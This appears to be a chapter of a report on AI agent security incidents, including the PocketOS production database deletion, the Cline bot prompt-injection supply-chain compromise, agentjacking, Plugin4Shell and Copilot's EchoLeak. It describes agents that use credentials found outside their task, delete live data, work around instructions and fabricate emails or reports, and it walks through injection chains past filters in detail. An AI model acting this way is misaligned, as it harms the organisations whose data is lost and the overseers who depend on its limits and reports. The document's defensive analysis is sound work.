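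Adversa chose the 100 agents for "class coverage and market relevance, not exhaustiveness", so the 11% is a share of a hand-picked list, in which a product with millions of users counts the same as one with a few thousand. Adversa also says that 83% of the credit it gave for defences has no public evidence behind it, such as published research or code that outsiders can inspect. The ranking of well-defended agents therefore depends largely on what their makers claim.

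In Adversa's report, whether an agent executes tools accounts for 76% of the variation in blast radius, and a sandbox cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. These figures describe relationships between Adversa's own scores and don't come from counting actual attacks. The underlying advice, to ask first whether an agent executes tools and then whether it does so in a sandbox, is still sound and agrees with what Pan and colleagues heard from teams that run agents. Neelou and colleagues also advise scoring an agent twice, as the vendor ships it and as the customer has configured it, because the two scores can differ by more than whole classes of agent do.

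They judge that 38% of the agents can complete an irreversible action before any monitoring could plausibly respond. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, because irreversible calls can be a tiny share of traffic even when a large share of products can make them unobserved.

Cyera, a data security company, collected incidents instead. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, research, the press and online discussions. They cleaned and sorted the records with a series of Claude prompts, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker. Cyera sells data loss prevention and Agent Guardian, products that address the kind of harm the study describes.

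The largest category, with 137 incidents, is damage in the real world:

| Type of damage | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or destroyed code | 65 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Silent corruption, such as invented records | 23 |
| Financial loss | 19 |

Another 59 incidents involved poor access control or agents getting around restrictions, and 22 exposed data or secrets. The three categories add up to 218, not 188, and Halamish and Tokarev do not explain the difference. Some incidents may belong to more than one category.

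Several of the examples are solid, including the PocketOS deletion and an outage of about 13 hours at Amazon's cloud business, where an agent's fix for a problem was to delete and recreate part of a live environment. Others are weaker. Some rest on a single user's bug report. The exposure of customer records at Sears involved a publicly accessible database, which is an ordinary configuration error even if a chatbot produced some of the data. Three incidents each involve a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, so one story may have been counted more than once.

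The mix of incidents also depends on which ones people notice and report. A deleted database is hard to overlook, and programmers routinely file public bug reports about their tools. A company whose assistant showed a salary file to the wrong employee may never find out, and has little reason to publish it if it does. Halamish and Tokarev think that exposed secrets and poor access control are heavily underreported, so the count of 22 exposures against 65 deletions doesn't show that leaks are rarer.

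The collection does establish that agents cause serious damage without any attacker, and in more than a handful of cases. Anthropic's guide for security chiefs puts the agent-specific risk "near zero" for an agent that takes in no untrusted content. That may be true of prompt injection, but not of mistakes such as these.

The collection cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep increase from December, which they attribute to the spread of coding agents in companies. According to Stein's figures, monthly downloads of agent tools grew more than a hundredfold between January 2025 and February 2026. With that much growth, incidents could rise steeply even if each agent were becoming safer.

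## A coding agent that deleted a production database: PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working on the company's systems deleted the database behind that service. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. No attacker was involved, and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

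Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the following day. By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch, meaning its login details did not match what the system required. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk, at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. Deleting the volume required a Railway token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. A single request deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with the live production database that customers depend on and its backups.

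On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When Crane wrote the post, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. News reports often give that figure as the length of the outage. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane.

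Railway published its own account the following Tuesday, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms that an agent found a token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's API carried out the request immediately. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it covered the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion is therefore well documented, but the evidence for the agent's earlier steps and its instructions comes mainly from Crane, who was already consulting lawyers.

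### The agent's guess

Crane believes the agent mistook the volume for one that belonged only to staging. Both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules warned the model against destructive actions, but no software enforced them.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle unclear instructions in this kind of work. The researchers built 69 groups of routine tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a test system, and varied only the wording of the request. The agents ran without human approval. The table covers the runs in which an agent acted, and a run can count in both of the last two rows.

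| Result when the agent acted | Request named the exact target | Request was most ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Did the right thing and nothing more | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Acted on a wrong object | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Went beyond the necessary scope | 31.4% | 87.0% |

Wrong guesses are almost inevitable when a phrase such as "the old one" fits several objects. It is more worrying that the agents acted in about 60% of the most ambiguous cases, when they could have asked. Higher stakes made little difference, as the agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request concerned a contained system and 64.0% when it concerned a shared or live one. Most of the models were smaller than Opus 4.6, so these percentages may not apply to it.

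A clearer request might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent came up with it on its own. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, a study closer to this case, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents went beyond the request in about 7,500 runs of harmless tasks, for example by deleting a backup of passwords during a cleanup. The rate was 5.4–27.7% with three products that let the agent proceed by default, and 0.2–4.5% with OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the harness.

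A harness that asked for approval before the deletion would therefore have given PocketOS a good chance of preventing it, provided that someone read the request. Claude Code users approve nearly all such prompts. A sandbox that blocked connections to Railway's management API would have been more reliable. Fixing a problem in staging seldom requires the ability to delete disks, and the block would have worked regardless of what the model concluded about the volume.

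### A token with more power than its purpose

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token. In Crane's view, Railway's tokens cannot be restricted at all, so every token has full permissions.

Abdelwahab disputes this. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, for one workspace or for one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave tokens too much access.

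A token limited to staging would have prevented the loss, but PocketOS needed this one to manage domains, presumably including those of its live service. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows, so a token for the production project might still have been able to delete the production volume. The only option Abdelwahab describes as having "granular permissions" is a login system for third-party apps. A token that could only change domains would have been safer, as would a separate program that held the token where the agent could not read it.

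Anthropic had already documented the model using credentials it had not been given. Its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an internal test in which an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where it was not logged in. The model searched for a way in, then found and used a misplaced token that it recognized as another user's. In another case, it found a token for the chat service Slack on the computer and used it to post a question in a public channel from its user's account. Anthropic had deliberately given the model broad permissions on that computer, but not a tool for this purpose.

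According to the same system card, Opus 4.6 was more careful than its predecessor with destructive commands, in tests that included wiping data volumes. A model that is more careful on average can still do great damage on a single occasion when it has access to a key with broad permissions.

### A deletion that took effect at once

Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API had no such delay. Abdelwahab explains that automated programs had always relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request immediately. Within days of the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

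Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message or email. That would have stopped this deletion if the approval had gone to a person who knew what the volume held. Another of his suggestions, typing the volume's name, would help much less, because an agent can type the name too. It would also disrupt legitimate programs that run unattended.

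A delay works for both people and programs. With one in place, the agent's request could at most have caused an outage, which PocketOS would have noticed within minutes and could have reversed without outside help. A delay gives less protection to data that nobody looks at for weeks.

### Backups stored with the data

According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself and stated in its documentation that wiping the volume deleted them. Abdelwahab says that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Neither account makes clear which copy Railway used for the recovery. For two days, the newest copy PocketOS could restore on its own was three months old.

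If PocketOS had kept a recent backup with another provider, under credentials the agent could not reach, it could have restored its data without waiting for Railway. The deletion would still have happened, and PocketOS would have lost any changes made since the last backup.

Railway may not be able to recover other customers' data in the same way. A customer who had lost data inside a database asked for the same help in a thread on Railway's help forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply said the two cases were very different because PocketOS had lost an entire volume, which Railway has safeguards for. To recover from a loss inside a database, a company needs a way to restore it to an earlier point in time. Railway added commands for this to its command-line tool in September (*Changelog #0306*, 2026). They restore the data to a separate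 service and leave the original untouched, so a mistaken restore doesn't destroy any data.

### Why the agent's "confession" explains little

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing".

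The agent's apology is weak evidence about the cause. A model answers a question about its own behaviour as it answers any other, by generating text that fits its prompt. By then the prompt would normally have contained the rules, the deletion and a question from a user who had just lost a database. Anyone who read the same material could have written much the same apology without knowing what had happened inside the model. For example, the model might have written that it had "guessed" even if it had never distinguished staging from production.

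The rule the agent quoted also fits the case poorly. It forbids destructive commands in git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command. After the deletion, the agent stretched the rule to cover it, which does not show that the rule influenced its choice at the time.

Transcripts from the model's training also give some direct reason for doubt. Anthropic reviewed them and found that the model sometimes misdescribed what a tool had returned or claimed to have used tools it had never called. The transcripts came from unfinished versions of the model, so they do not show how often the released model does this.

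Parts of the confession can be checked against the log of tool calls, which would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it. The log, the token's permissions and the API's behaviour are together enough to explain why the deletion succeeded, but the model's reason for deleting anything remains unknown.

### Later cases of mistaken surroundings and unneeded access

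In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 emptied a website's live database within ten minutes, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") (Antipov, 2026). The developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems. The agent used a tool that wipes and rebuilds a scratch database, but gave it the address of the live one. All 22 tables were affected, and two disappeared because the outdated files the tool used for rebuilding did not include them.

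This agent had full access from the start, so it did not have to search for a key. A separate test database and a read-only login to the live one would have prevented the loss. The cause is easier to establish than at PocketOS because the error is in the command itself. But the account comes from one developer's Reddit post, and the site was a personal project that the developer could largely restore.

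The tool came from Prisma, a company that makes database software. Writing for Prisma, Madden (2026) argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that losses of this kind "aren't really agent failures" but failures of tools. Madden is promoting Prisma's new version, which Madden says has no reset command or scratch database. Still, the argument fits the July case well, because a tool that wipes whatever database it is pointed at is also dangerous when a tired engineer uses it. It explains less of the PocketOS case, in which the agent also used a key that nobody had given it for the task.

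The evidence for a third case is thinner. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a sports competition show. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to the production server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. Both accounts could be true if a person gave an agent access it did not need. A backup system had also failed, so the editors had to recut the season from the surviving raw footage. Until someone publishes the server's logs, this should not count as a confirmed agent error.

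Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the opposite mistake, in which models treated real systems as part of a test. Claude models entered outside companies' systems during security exercises that were connected to the internet because of a configuration error. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This is the best documented of the later cases because Anthropic investigated and disclosed its own models' failures, though it was also judging its own work.

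Exposure of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time if nothing goes wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes an unnamed company where three developers had switched off approval for each command on machines that held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to discard them, so nothing was lost and the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. Cyera's count of 344 incidents probably does not include them, yet these agents had the same combination of access and freedom as the one that deleted PocketOS's database.

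### Would a careless engineer have done the same?

People deleted production databases long before they had agents. GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost one in 2017, and Ji and colleagues based some of their tasks on that incident. In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, says the agent simply "guessed wrong with root access" and asks why anyone gave it production credentials.

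This objection has considerable merit. An engineer with the same token could have made the same request, and Railway would have carried it out. Any control on the token, the API or the backups that would have protected PocketOS from the agent would also have protected it from a person. There is also no good evidence that agents make such mistakes more often than engineers do, because neither Ji and colleagues nor Qu and colleagues compare their agents with people doing the same tasks.

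The nine-second deletion time does little to answer the objection, because an engineer's request would have taken just as long. Speed matters more between meeting an obstacle and acting on it, when an engineer might have asked a colleague which volume was which. Crane does not say how long that took. In the July case, the agent kept sending routine progress reports for several minutes before it noticed the damage, and the developer had no reason to step in.

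Persistence makes more of a difference. Abdelwahab writes that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. The July agent is a counterexample, because it stopped and told the developer what it had done. The evidence is better for persistence before a mistake, when an agent cannot finish its task. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 impossible tasks on a computer with a graphical interface, it often worked around the problem without asking, even when its instructions discouraged this. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes made one up and sent it, whereas most employees would have replied that they couldn't find the email.

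The search for credentials is the largest difference. An engineer who lacks access to a system usually asks for it, partly because using a key found in someone else's files could get them fired. An agent faces no such penalty, and it can search every file it can read much faster than a person could. Varadarajan's question leaves out part of what happened, because PocketOS left a production credential in a file the agent could open but never assigned it to the agent for its task. A forgotten token is a modest risk if the only people who could find it have no reason to look, but a much larger one if an agent is searching the same files for a way past an error.

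## A coding agent that any stranger could start: Cline, February 2026

Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, had set up a bot in its software project that used Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot, and a weakness in the setup exposed the keys Cline uses to publish its software. On 17 February 2026, somebody used one of those keys to release an unauthorised version, which stayed online for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads.

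### Why a build pipeline holds publishing keys

After a build pipeline tests and packages a change, it uploads the package to a registry, a site from which other computers download software. Cline distributes its command-line program through npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, and its extension for code editors through separate marketplaces. Registries accept uploads only from authorized publishers, so the pipeline needs proof of authorization, usually a secret key. Anyone who copies the key can publish under the company's name, and computers that update automatically will install whatever that person publishes.

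Cline's pipeline ran on GitHub Actions, a GitHub service that runs jobs automatically. One job published a test version every night, and another started whenever someone opened an issue, GitHub's name for a bug report or request. Each job had its own temporary machine and permissions, but the jobs shared a cache, where they could store downloaded software components to avoid fetching them again.

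### From a bug report to the keys

Cline added the bot on 21 December 2025. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* describes a route from the bot to the publishing keys that a security researcher found within days. Any GitHub user could start the bot by opening an issue, and the bot copied the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt. Claude had shell access, so it could run any command on the job's machine, and a stranger could use the title to get code run there. That code could write to the shared cache, even though the bot didn't need a cache. The nightly release job, which held the publishing keys, later loaded components from the same cache and ran them.

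When Khan tried a planted title on a copy of Cline's project, Claude followed it in every test. The bot ran Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted 99.5% of attempts in the public hijacking competition. The setup probably explains the difference. Cline's job put the title inside the instructions Cline had written, so little marked it as a stranger's text. The planted instruction was also to install a software package, which coding agents do all the time.

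The keys Cline used to publish test versions could also publish production versions, because the editor marketplaces tie a key to the publisher, npm ties it to the package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each production release. But that approval was a step in Cline's own pipeline, and someone who holds the key can upload a package without running the pipeline.

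### Limited permissions and a shared cache

A reviewer who looked only at the bot's permissions would have found little wrong. It could read Cline's code, which was already public, and write to issues. The only secret in its environment was the key Cline used to call Claude. Willison (2026), in a note on *Clinejection*, points out that keeping the publishing secrets away from the bot limited the damage a prompt injection could do. The bot would have seemed to have only two of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It read untrusted input and could communicate externally, but apart from that key it had no access to anything sensitive.

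The release job would probably have passed a review as well, since it did not read strangers' bug reports. The danger came from the cache the two jobs shared, which was not in either job's list of permissions. Khan says developers often misunderstand this part of GitHub Actions, because a job can write to the cache even if its configuration never refers to caching. To know what an agent can reach, a company therefore has to check what the agent can write to and which more privileged programs will later read from the same place.

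Shell access made the weakness practical to exploit. A bot that could only read files and label issues could not have altered the cache, whatever its prompt contained. Cline concedes in its *Post-mortem* that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell.

None of the later steps depended on AI. Khan notes that cache tampering and key theft are well-documented techniques. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) compares the case with a December 2024 attack on the software project Ultralytics, which involved no agent. In that attack, the attackers got code into a build pipeline through a badly configured trigger. Cline's agent gave outsiders an easier way in, because they needed only a sentence in a bug report. A conventional sorting script would only have categorized a report with the same title.

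Cline could have known about the risk, because CyberScoop had covered a warning from the security company Aikido about agents that read outsiders' text in build pipelines. Khan says Cline's configuration matched that pattern exactly.

### Nearly seven weeks of warning

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the bot |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the weakness privately, through GitHub and by email |
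| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and gets no substantive answer |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue with a planted instruction in its title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the findings, and Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes and starts replacing its keys |
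| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan they hold working keys, and Khan alerts Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked every old key |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Somebody publishes version 2.3.0 of the command-line program on npm |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

Removing the bot closed the way in but didn't disable any keys that someone might already have copied. On 9 February Cline deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's management page, which showed no active keys because it didn't list the exposed one. Trying the old key would have shown within seconds that it still worked. The anonymous message was a second chance to find the mistake, and Cline later admitted to Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully instead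 of treating the replacement as complete.

Cline also had a safer way to publish, called trusted publishing. The pipeline proves its identity to npm for each run, so nobody has to store a lasting key. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that earlier legitimate releases had gone out this way. But npm still accepted the old key, so the safer method gave Cline little protection. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* describes the attacker as having bypassed trusted publishing with a long-lived key.

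StepSecurity, the company Likhith writes for, flagged the release 14 minutes after publication because it had come from a user account instead of the pipeline. StepSecurity sells this kind of monitoring, but any user can check whether a new version of a package lacks its usual proof of origin. The company also recommends waiting a couple of days before installing new versions, which would have prevented this installation but also delays urgent security fixes.

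### What the release did to users

Cline compared version 2.3.0 with the previous release and found the program byte-for-byte identical. Somebody had added a single instruction that installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate project, that no malicious code reached anyone, and that nobody accessed user data. It also audited every release since 21 December on all its distribution channels and found no other unauthorised releases.

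That audit covered what Cline had distributed, not what happened on users' computers, so the statement about user data is an inference from the contents of the release. That inference is reasonable because the added instruction only installed a program and did not collect anything.

Security companies disagreed about how serious the release was. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a copy of the official advisory, rates the severity as low. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs also considered the impact low, telling The Hacker News (2026) that the release installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. Likhith calls OpenClaw particularly dangerous to install because it can run commands and read passwords, and older versions contained a critical flaw. That flaw should not have mattered here, because it affected versions before 2026.1.29 and the release fetched the latest one. Without its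 background service, OpenClaw could do little on its own, so the low rating seems right for the harm done.

It seems wrong as a measure of the access the attacker had gained, because they could have used the same key to send a password stealer to the same computers. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, quotes the security company Socket as saying that the program usually gets around 90,000 downloads a week. At that rate, an eight-hour window would bring about 4,300 downloads, close to the 4,000 that StepSecurity counted. So the attacker did not have to persuade anyone to install the release, because people and automated systems were fetching Cline's latest version anyway.

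The weakness had also exposed the publishing keys for the editor extension, which has a far larger audience, with more than five million installations. Cline says it successfully replaced those keys on 9 February. A day later, the anonymous sender claimed to have a working key for one of the editor marketplaces, but nobody has publicly confirmed that.

Nobody has explained why the release installed OpenClaw. The attacker may have wanted an agent because it can already run commands and read files, and looks like ordinary developer software. Snyk describes an attack from August 2025 that used agents in this way. Malicious versions of Nx, a set of programming tools, started the coding agents already on victims' computers with their permission checks switched off, then used them to search for secrets.

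### What is known about the attacker's route

The weakness is well established, because the bot's configuration was public and Cline has confirmed that the weakness could expose the keys. Cline has also confirmed that somebody used the surviving npm key on 17 February. It is less certain that the weakness led to that use.

The best evidence comes from *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026). Bargury used an AI tool to help search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered the deleted issue of 28 January, whose title contained an instruction modelled on Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests on a separate, publicly visible copy of the project, not on Cline's own. The person behind the unknown account probably found the tests there while Cline was still ignoring the private report.

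Khan's article is unlikely to have caused the theft, because the planted issue appeared 12 days before the article. The article also led to the bot's removal, so the bot no longer existed when the unauthorised release came out. The usual account, also given by Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, is that an attacker read the article and struck eight days later.

The remaining steps are inferences: that the planted title made Claude run the attacker's code, that this code altered the cache, that the release job then leaked the npm key, and that the same person published version 2.3.0. The timing supports them, since the account kept opening test issues until 31 January, the day the release jobs began to fail. But the attacker deleted the code the title pointed to, and Bargury could not recover it. Khan calls the bot the most obvious path for the tampering but does not treat this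 as proved, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. The Hacker News overstates the evidence by presenting the full chain as "exactly what happened". GitHub's log of what Claude did on 28 January would probably settle the matter.

Bargury concludes that the attacker was a bug hunter making a point. The same account had probed a test project that the software company New Relic had opened to bug hunters, and the release did no obvious damage. Bargury may be right, but most bug hunters would not install software on thousands of strangers' computers to make a point.

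### What Cline changed

Cline has removed the bot and says that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell access. Jobs that handle publishing keys no longer use the cache. Cline now releases to npm only through trusted publishing, so there is no long-lived npm key to steal. When it replaces a key, it must now test that the old one no longer works. The company was also setting up a formal process for security reports and bringing in outside auditors.

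Two of these changes depend on each other. Trusted publishing would have made a copied key useless on 17 February, but it does not stop an intruder who is already running code inside the release job, because the intruder can publish to npm under the job's identity while it runs. Keeping the cache out of release jobs prevents an intruder from getting in that way and adds only a few minutes to the build. It also protects Cline if another job is hijacked, whether or not that job uses AI. Khan had also advised publishing nightly versions under a separate package name with separate keys, but Cline's list of changes does not include this.

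### The same weakness in other developer agents

Researchers reported related problems in several other developer agents in 2026. The cases below are demonstrations, although two involved agents that companies were running.

The closest parallel to Cline involves the companies that make the agents. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security showed how to steal build-pipeline secrets from the GitHub projects of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026). All three companies were running their own coding agents with default settings. In Anthropic's case, an instruction planted in a GitHub issue caused code to run on the job's machine and exposed keys for GitHub and for Anthropic's API. Anthropic issued several patches, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found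 in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*. Customers received similar defaults, so a team could have been exposed in the same way without making a mistake. Cline's configuration was careless, but these results suggest that better-resourced companies also found it hard to configure their agents safely.

Requiring a person to start the agent does not necessarily prevent an attack. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an authorised break-in test that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on a proprietary assistant for GitHub issues. The assistant read an issue only after a developer tagged it. But GitHub can hide parts of an issue's text from people, and the assistant read the raw version, so a developer could tag an issue that looked harmless. The assistant could run only commands from an approved list, but some of those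 commands could start others. The testers used them to take over the assistant's environment, which had access to cloud storage holding copies of other projects. The assistant's developers had argued that anyone who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". That is hard to defend when people cannot see everything the agent will read. The testers worked in an isolated copy of the system and reported their findings to the developers.

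In "agentjacking", the planted text arrives through an error report. Many companies use Sentry to collect reports of crashes in their websites and apps. The key for submitting reports is public by design, because visitors' browsers need it, so a stranger can submit a false report. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix recent errors, the agent fetches the reports through MCP and may follow an instruction in the false one, with all of the developer's access. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, from June 2026, describes this as controlled testing but also says that agents at real organisations acted on the planted errors. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports an 85% success rate across more than 100 targets, with agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Instructing the agents to ignore untrusted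 data did not stop the attacks.

Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations with usable public keys. That figure overstates the number at risk, since a false report does harm only if an agent reads it and can run commands. Tenet sells security for agents, so it benefits from a large number. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet contacted it on 3 June, but SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that a broader fix remains difficult. A filter may recognise Tenet's wording, but it can't reliably tell a real crash report from an invented one. A company can protect itself better by running the agent in a sandbox without access to its keys.

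The Azure DevOps case shows that an agent can leak data without running any of the attacker's code. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, reviewing changes and managing projects. *Invisible Ink* (2026) credits the proof of concept to Manifold Security and dates it to 21 July. In it, an attacker with access to one project hid text in the description of a proposed code change. A colleague then asked an agent to review the change. The agent read the hidden text, fetched confidential pages from a second project that the colleague could open but the attacker could not, and posted them where the attacker could read them. Microsoft already had a safeguard that marks untrusted text for the model. According to *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), the safeguard covered project pages and pipeline results but not descriptions of proposed changes.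 Microsoft acknowledged the report. Extending the safeguard to those descriptions would make the attack harder, but restricting the agent to the project under review would have prevented this leak even if the model had obeyed the hidden text.

Coding agents also take in code through plugins, which add tools and instructions. A marketplace can protect users by pinning each plugin to a reviewed version. In September, the security company AIR disclosed in *Plugin4Shell* that this protection could fail in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that the code they received matched it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code after the review, and the agent would install it without asking the user.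 Any stranger could start the Cline bot, but exploiting this flaw required control of a repository, which an attacker might gain by taking over the account of a popular plugin's owner. The flaw was not in the model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

AIR says marketplaces cannot fix the flaw and users have to update their agents. *Plugin4Shell* (2026), a Digital Matters guide dated 6 October, lists Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 as fixed versions but warns that the problem was not fully resolved. Even a working pin guarantees only that users get the reviewed version, which may itself be unsafe. Snyk, which offers an open-source scanner for such add-ons, found security flaws in 36% of the agent "skills" it examined on public sharing sites, and some of those skills were built to steal passwords.

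## An internal assistant that could leak company data: Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak that material by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to open the email, because Copilot would find it while answering an ordinary work question. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak and published it in June, after Microsoft had fixed it.

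The agents at PocketOS and Cline did harm by running commands. EchoLeak needed only an assistant that searched for information and displayed an answer.

### How an outsider's email ends up beside confidential documents

A language model learns little in training about any one company's contracts or meetings, so an internal assistant looks them up when someone asks, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant's software searches the material the employee has permission to open and copies the most relevant passages into the prompt along with the question. The model then writes an answer from them. According to Aim's report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Copilot searched the employee's mailbox, stored files, the company's internal SharePoint sites and the chat history in Teams.

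Searches of this kind usually match passages by meaning. A common method converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers, and then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Microsoft has not published how Copilot's search works, but Ravia assumes a similar method for the sake of explanation.

The search selects for relevance, not trustworthiness. If an employee asks how parental leave works, the search might return the official policy, a private message to the employee's manager and a stranger's email that claims to explain leave. The model receives all three as text in the same prompt. Outsiders could therefore add text to Copilot's prompt, even though only employees could ask it questions.

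### EchoLeak's path through Copilot's defences

Microsoft had put protections at several points between the inbox and the outside world, and the researchers found a way past each one.

The first was a filter that checked incoming content for prompt injection. The researchers' email read like instructions to an employee, and the filter let it through. Business mail is full of such instructions, so a filter that blocked them all would block much legitimate mail. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real attacks to train these filters on.

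Copilot then had to retrieve the email. The researchers made this more likely by covering many subjects in the email that employees commonly ask about. In their test, Copilot retrieved it in response to questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate. The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that nobody had to open or click anything, but it still depended on the employee asking Copilot a question close enough to something in the email.

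Once the email was in the prompt, the model followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive information from the rest of the prompt. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is an example of the confused deputy problem David C describes, because the model used the employee's access to carry out a stranger's instructions.

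The model wrote the stolen information into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot's software was supposed to remove links to outside sites before the answer appeared, but it missed some link formats, including the one used here.

The last protection was in the web page that displayed the answer. It allowed the browser to load images only from approved domains, most of them Microsoft's own, and the attacker's server was not among them. But one approved domain belonged to a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser sent a request containing the data to the Teams service, which passed it on to the attacker's server. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, but unlike the Teams route, it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

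They also got Copilot to omit the email from its cited sources, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect that a stranger's message had influenced the answer.

### How displaying an answer can send data out

Copilot clearly met two of Willison's three conditions for data theft, since it read both private documents and email from strangers. The third, a channel for sending data out, is harder to see because Copilot didn't use a tool to send anything in this attack.

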